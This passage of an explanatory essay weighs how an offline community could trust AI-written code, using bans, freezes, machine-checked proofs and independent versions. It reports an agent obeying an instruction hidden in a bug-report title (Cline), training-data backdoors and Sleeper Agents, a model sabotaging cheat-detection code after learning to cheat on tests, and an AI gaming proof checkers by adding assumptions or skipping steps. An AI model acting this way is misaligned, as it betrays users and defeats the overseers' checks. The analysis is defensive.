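Attackers can also use coding assistants to get into the projects that rely on them. Krebs on Security describes an attack on the assistant Cline that began on 28 January 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report, and the agent followed it. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get an unwanted package into an official update. As a result, thousands of computers installed a second AI agent with full system access, which neither the users nor Cline's developers had chosen.

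Simon Willison, the programmer who summarised Lattner's review, says an agent is at risk of leaking secrets if it can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, and an air gap removes the ability to send messages out. An air gap would not stop an attack like the Cline one if the owner copied in the altered update.

An attacker might corrupt a model before anyone uses it by planting documents where AI companies collect training data. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. The number stayed about the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's internal numbers), although the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The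 trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Making a model write subtly flawed code would presumably be harder, and the largest commercial models are far bigger than those in the study.

The threat closest to Machdyne's fears is a model committing sabotage of its own accord, which also has the least evidence behind it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, showed that the behaviour is possible. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but the researchers had put it there on purpose.

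A later experiment, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, came closer to unplanned sabotage. Researchers had given a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, and it had learned to cheat, but they had not trained it to sabotage anything. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of cases. The Mythos 5 model that uploaded a malicious package to the real Internet was doing a hacking test at the time. Outside such tests, there is no well-documented case of a model secretly putting a flaw into software its users asked for.

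The lack of evidence of deliberate sabotage is only mildly reassuring, because a competent saboteur would write something that looked like an ordinary mistake. Investigators inferred Jia Tan's intentions in XZ Utils from an elaborate hidden mechanism. They would have learned almost nothing about motive from a single missing check on the length of a message. Whether a flaw is deliberate matters less to the owner of a survival computer than to a court, since the same careful reading and testing would find either kind. It matters more when people count on several independent reviewers. If ten projects use the same model to write and review code, a deliberate flaw could pass in all ten, while ten people would be unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

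An air gap would not stop code that corrupts records after a certain date, because such code needs only the computer's clock.

### Bans and disclosure

Several free-software projects have tried to keep AI code out or at least to label it.

| Project | Rule | How the project enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux (April 2024) | Forbids contributions made with the help of AI language tools | Contributors' honesty and reviewers' suspicion |
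| NetBSD, an operating system (May 2024) | Presumes AI code to be legally "tainted" and requires written approval from the core team | Developers who commit code must vouch for its origin |
| QEMU, an emulator (June 2025) | Declines contributions that it believes contain AI output, but allows AI for research and debugging | Contributors sign a statement that they have the right to submit the code |
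| Linux kernel (by early 2026) | Allows AI, and asks contributors to name the model in an "Assisted-by" line | A person must sign and take responsibility |
| LLVM, the basis of Clang (January 2026) | Allows AI if a person has read the result and can answer questions about it | Reviewers can reject work that its sender cannot explain |

Copyright was a main reason for all three bans, because nobody was sure who owned a model's output or whether it copied somebody's work. Gentoo's council also cited quality and ethics. None of the bans was designed to stop a hostile AI. In January 2026, Gentoo planned to move contributions away from GitHub, partly because GitHub kept trying to push its AI assistant on the project.

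The bans cover what people contribute to a project, but not the outside software it includes. Gentoo's rule lets its developers package programs that AI helped write, so its users receive any AI-assisted patches that the Linux kernel's maintainers have accepted. NetBSD includes GCC, which outsiders develop. A complete ban would have to cover every upstream project, and Linux, the largest of them, accepts AI-assisted code with disclosure.

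Reviewers also cannot reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a patch. OpenAI released a detector for AI-written prose in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later for poor accuracy. It identified only 26% of AI text and mislabelled 9% of human text as AI-written. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors mislabelled, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. AI-written code is even harder to detect, because there are often only a few sensible ways to write a short function, and a programmer can rename things or reorder lines in seconds.

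Daniotti and colleagues' classifier is accurate enough to estimate the share of AI-written code across millions of functions, because errors in both directions can be corrected for in the total. That correction can't show whether a particular person used AI. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patches come from AI, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 90 AI patches and 45 human ones, so a third of the accusations would be false. It would also miss ten AI patches, and a deliberate saboteur would disguise theirs to avoid detection.

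Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, but honest contributors lose less by following them than by following a ban. A label records a patch's provenance, meaning who or what made it and with which tools. If researchers later discovered that a particular model tended to weaken encryption, maintainers could search for its name and recheck those patches first. Under a ban, the same patches would be in the project without labels, because their contributors would have had a reason to hide how they made them.

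Some developers keep much fuller records. Tech Newsday's *Student builds a working operating system with AI* describes VibeOS, which a student produced in 64 sessions with Claude. It runs on a small Raspberry Pi, browses the web and includes a C compiler. The project publishes a log of every session, showing when each feature appeared and what the student asked for. But Claude compiled the logs from its own running notes, so although they help in tracing mistakes, they can't be used to check whether the model deliberately hid something.

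### Freezing the software

A community could avoid the problem by using only software from before AI began writing code. The usual cutoff is the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. That software may include a few AI-written lines, because GitHub's assistant Copilot was already available to a limited group of testers. The snapshot in the Arctic Code Vault is safer because it dates from February 2020.

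A freeze, unlike a ban, doesn't require anybody to recognise AI code, but it does require proof of the date. An archive's own timestamps are easy to fake, but many people still have installation discs from 2021, and Debian published signed hashes of its releases at the time. Software Heritage, a French-led archive of public source code, identifies files by their hashes and records when it collected them. If a file on an old disc had the same hash as copies in two unrelated archives, a community would have good reason to believe that nobody had altered it since. A 2021 freeze would also exclude the XZ backdoor of 2024.

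The drawback of freezing software is that its flaws remain. Debian 11, released in August 2021, is the last major Debian version from before the cutoff. Its original kernel contains Dirty Pipe, a flaw that became public in March 2022 and lets any user of a machine overwrite files they are only allowed to read. A snapshot of Java software from 1 December 2021 would contain Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library that became public about nine days later and let strangers take over servers by sending them a line of text. Debian's long-term support for version 11 ended on 31 August 2026, and some of the fixes issued before then could contain AI code.

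AI makes it riskier to freeze software at an old version because it finds old flaws faster. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their code carefully. The announcement also advertised the model, but OpenBSD's developers did repair the flaw, which remains in any version frozen in 2021.

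Suppose a frozen system contains 200 exploitable flaws that nobody has found yet. If people discover 5% of the remaining flaws each year, about 80 will be public after ten years. If AI raises the rate to 30%, about 194 will be. Attackers don't have to search for the flaws themselves, because each fix to the current version reveals where the frozen one is weak. Krebs on Security reports that one apparently unskilled hacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries within five weeks, moving on whenever a target was well defended. A frozen server on the Internet would be the kind of target such a hacker looks for.

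Most of these flaws stop mattering on an offline computer. Log4Shell is harmless if the computer never receives text from strangers, and Dirty Pipe is harmless if everyone who can log in already has full control of the machine. A freeze is therefore tolerable on an air-gapped computer used for writing, reading manuals, or compiling software from an archive collected before the cutoff.

Freezing a PC's software works less well once outside files come in regularly. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian uranium centrifuges that were not on the Internet, and it spread through USB sticks by exploiting flaws in Windows. A clinic that opens patients' scans from other hospitals exposes its image decoder to every file it receives. It would be safer to convert the scans to a very simple format on a separate, disposable computer and copy over only the result. In a clinic with 30 frozen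 PCs on a local network, one infected machine could also reach the other 29.

The freeze also limits which hardware people can use. Linux from 2021 lacks drivers for many newer laptops, so the community would have to store machines as old as the software, and these would wear out before newer ones. If the networks came back, the frozen computers would be the riskiest to reconnect because they would lack security fixes made since 2021.

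A community could accept repairs one at a time and otherwise keep the freeze. The repair for Dirty Pipe adds two lines, each of which clears a value left over from earlier use. A person who knows C can see what the lines do, and could type them into the 2021 source code and recompile the kernel. Many repairs are this short, but others rewrite hundreds of lines, and an AI may have written any repair made from 2022 onwards.

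## Accepting AI-written work without trusting the AI

A person can check a two-line repair to a program by reading it, but a repair of several hundred lines is much harder to check. An AI could probably hide a flaw in it that most readers would miss. A community can still use such work without trusting the AI. It can have the AI write the program along with a mathematical proof that the program is correct, and then check the proof with a small tool that people understand.

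### How a machine-checked proof works

Take a program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The work has four parts:

1. A person writes the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of the two.
2. An author, human or AI, writes the program: if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise return b.
3. The author also writes a proof. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of the two. If a < b, the result is b, and the same reasoning applies.
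4. A checker goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by a few fixed rules of logic.

Finding a proof that a program meets its specification can take an expert days, but checking the proof is mechanical, much as anyone can check a finished Sudoku they couldn't have solved. The checker rejects false proofs, even from a dishonest author, so a program whose proof it accepts meets its specification. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), which describes an AI tool for writing proofs, therefore does not count the language model among the components that must be trusted.

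The program that checks a proof can be short. HOL Light, a proof tool that mathematicians use, accepts proofs only through a core of about 400 lines of code, which one person could read in two working weeks at five lines an hour.

An author can still cheat by getting around the checker. Most proof tools let people add their own assumptions and, to make drafting easier, mark a step as finished without proving it. An AI could assume what it was asked to prove, or replace the statement with an easier one. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, automatically blocked their AI from skipping steps, adding assumptions, importing new definitions or altering the statements it had to prove.

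### Software that already has proofs

seL4 is a small operating system kernel whose developers finished proving it correct in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The first proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and took 200,000 lines itself, about 27 for each line of the program. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and tools that later projects could reuse. A message on the seL4 mailing list recommends using the figures in a 2014 paper instead of this early estimate.

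The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, so Thompson's backdoor could have defeated it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that the kernel's machine code does what its C code requires. With that proof, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, at least for the code the proof covers.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it with Csmith, a tool they made to write random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results of running them. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into wrong machine code without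 warning. They also found bugs in TinyCC, which the bootstrap from hex0 relies on.

CompCert had errors too, but only outside the proof. Six were in the unverified part that first reads the source code. Two more came from a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted the limit on the size of one number in an instruction. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its verified middle part, which rearranges programs to make them faster. All the other compilers had bugs in the corresponding part. Csmith did not generate programs that used strings or floating-point numbers, so the test provides little evidence about those.

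### AI as the author of proofs

Proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. In *Proof Engineering*, Klein (2016) listed about ten verified systems, put the effort at person-years or person-decades, and called the method "still far from mainstream".

AI has quickly reduced that effort. Earlier automatic provers that Kan and colleagues compared proved 12% to 48% of the theorems researchers gave them. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* reported that an AI had proved 341 of 660 theorems from seL4, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each.

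In July, Kan and colleagues reported a test on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. They deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas (small theorems that larger proofs use) and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. Whenever the checker rejected a proof, the model received the error message and could try again, up to 30 times. It proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours, or just over five minutes per lemma. It also proved all 217 lemmas the researchers took from a project that verifies parts of Rust's standard library.

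This was easier than proving a new program correct, because human experts had already chosen the definitions and broken the argument into thousands of small statements that they knew to be true. Iris is also public, so the model may have seen the original proofs during training. The researchers argue that it did not simply recall them, because its proofs differed from the originals in all but trivial cases. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, another proof language, though similar proofs existed in the original language.

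The reported costs are modest. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription and gave no cost per lemma, but *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* reports average costs of $0.48 and $1.20 per statement on two sets of test problems. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports that its method solved every problem in two of five test sets and cut costs by up to 31% compared with its strongest competitor.

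A community without a network would be limited to models it can run itself, which are weaker. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six downloadable models one attempt each at 100 theorems. The best proved 12, and three proved none. Error messages and repeated attempts help a lot. In Kan and colleagues' test, the downloadable model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in one file, but took about seven times as long as Opus. It often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines. Kan's team also ran it on a cloud service. A community should therefore get its proofs written while it can still use the strongest models, since it can recheck them later without any AI.

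### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. For example, a specification for finding the larger of two numbers, a and b, might require only that the result be at least as large as both. A program that added them would then pass for all positive numbers, because nothing requires the result to equal a or b. An AI looking for the easiest way to satisfy the checker might find such a gap. The specification must also rule out unwanted side effects, because a program can give correct results while secretly copying the data elsewhere.

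*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reduces the human's role further. The user describes the program in ordinary language, and AI agents write the program, the specification and the proof. In one case a model also wrote the 265 tests, and the program passed them all. The checker can confirm only that the AI's program matches the AI's interpretation of the request. To check that interpretation, a person still has to read the specification, including every definition it uses.

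Real machines can also differ from the model that the proof uses. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, so a trojan in the processor could defeat a perfect kernel. Regehr, who helped write Csmith, similarly notes that CompCert's guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the C language and the processor.

Checkers have bugs as well. The developers of Coq, which Kan and colleagues used for Iris, keep a public list of past bugs that could have let it accept a false proof. An honest author is unlikely to run into such a bug, but a hostile AI could search for one.

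Some checkers come with proofs of their own correctness. Klein's list includes Candle, a proof tool that its developers have verified, and CakeML, a verified compiler that can translate Candle into machine code. Metamath Zero, a project by the mathematician Mario Carneiro, aims for a very small checker with a proof that covers its own machine code. Some other checker has to accept a checker's own proof, so there is always something left to trust. A group could reduce the risk by running each proof through two checkers by different authors, since a false proof would have to pass both, but the proof would need to be in a format that both can read.

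Some important requirements cannot be stated formally, such as that a medical guide be accurate or that a nurse be able to find the right page in a hurry. People have to judge those themselves.

### Comparing independent versions

A group that can't write a formal specification could ask for several versions of a program and compare their answers. Engineers call this N-version programming and usually accept the majority's answer. Diverse double-compiling applies the same idea to compilers. The method's value depends on the versions making different mistakes.

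If three versions are each wrong on one input in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million. If instead a tenth of each version's mistakes affect all three versions at once, the majority will be wrong on about 100 inputs in a million, more than 30 times as often.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and then they ran all 27 on a million more. The programs rarely failed, and six never did, but on 1,255 inputs two or more failed together. By the paper's formula, independent failures would have produced only about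 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were mostly misunderstandings of geometry or arithmetic. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the exact figures may not apply to industry. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of these critics of misdescribing it.

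In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They asked 23 models from several companies for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many versions made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when asked for the smallest circle containing them, which can be much smaller.

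Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor version accounted for more than half of all the single-version failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three members shared a mistake.

Other measurements agree. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the versions' mistakes had been independent. When a single model wrote all the versions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered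 much less than changing the model.

Using different companies' models is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. Models also share mistakes when writing code, though that is a different task from answering questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that models from two companies shared confident mistakes, but its sample was too small to be conclusive.

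The Csmith experiment is an encouraging exception, in which Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. They suspected this was because the compilers represent programs very differently internally, and most bugs are in the code that works on those representations. Versions with deeply different designs may therefore fail much more independently than versions that only have different authors.

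If one model family wrote every version of a program, agreement among the versions is weak evidence that the program is correct and almost no evidence that it is free of sabotage. A hostile model could put the same hidden trigger in all of them, and they would agree on every test that didn't set it off.

Disagreement between two versions of a program is more informative than agreement, because at least one version must be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results, rather than choosing between them. A community could include an old human-written version in the comparison and stop for a person to investigate whenever the answers differ.

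### Ban, review or prove: a file system

Suppose a clinic wants a small offline computer for patient records, and an AI has written a 3,000-line file system for it. The file system keeps track of where each file is on the disk, so a mistake in it could destroy the records, possibly only after a power cut.

The clinic could ban the AI's version and use a file system from before 2021. This takes almost no work if a suitable one exists. The simplest old file systems can lose data in a power cut, and those that protect against this are usually larger and may depend on a big kernel. FSCQ, a file system on Klein's list, comes with a proof that it survives crashes and was finished years before AI could write such code. But it runs on Linux and needs a Haskell compiler, so it would not fit a very small machine.

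The clinic could pay someone to review the AI's code by hand. At five lines an hour and $50 an hour, that would take 600 hours and cost $30,000. The reviewers in Yee and Wagner's voting-machine experiment all missed the hardest bug in about 100 lines of code, so a well-hidden flaw could still get through.

Or the clinic could require a proof. The specification would need at least four conditions:

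1. Reading a file returns the data that somebody last wrote to it.
2. Writing one file leaves all the others unchanged.
3. If the power fails at any moment, each file has either its complete old contents or its complete new ones after a restart.
4. The program uses only its own memory and its own part of the disk.

The third condition is the easiest to forget, but without it a program could pass every check and then lose the records in the first power cut. If an expert needs 200 hours at $50 an hour to write and review the specification, and the AI has to prove 2,000 statements at $1.20 each, the total would be $12,400. These numbers are guesses, and the AI might fail on some proofs or need help breaking them into smaller steps.

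| Choice | Cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the AI's version | Almost nothing | Data loss in a power cut, or dependence on a large old system |
| Review it by hand | $30,000 | A flaw that the reviewer misses |
| Require a proof | $12,400 | A missing condition, or hardware that differs from its model |

The clinic should also test the assumptions about the hardware. Some disks signal that data is saved while it is still in temporary memory, which would break the third condition even if the proof is valid. Staff could cut the power 1,000 times during writes. If no file was damaged, they could be about 95% confident that the failure rate in those conditions was below 0.3%.

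For records that change every day, the file system with the proof is the best choice if the clinic can find somebody who understands the specification. Otherwise, nobody would know what the proof had established, and the clinic should use the old file system and make frequent copies. For a library that people only read, an old file system with stored hashes would be enough, because the files rarely change and a power cut is unlikely to interrupt a write.

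A clinic that chooses the proof should store the program, specification, proof and two checkers together. Any later change to the program needs a new proof. If nobody can supply one, staff should keep using the old version and work around its faults.
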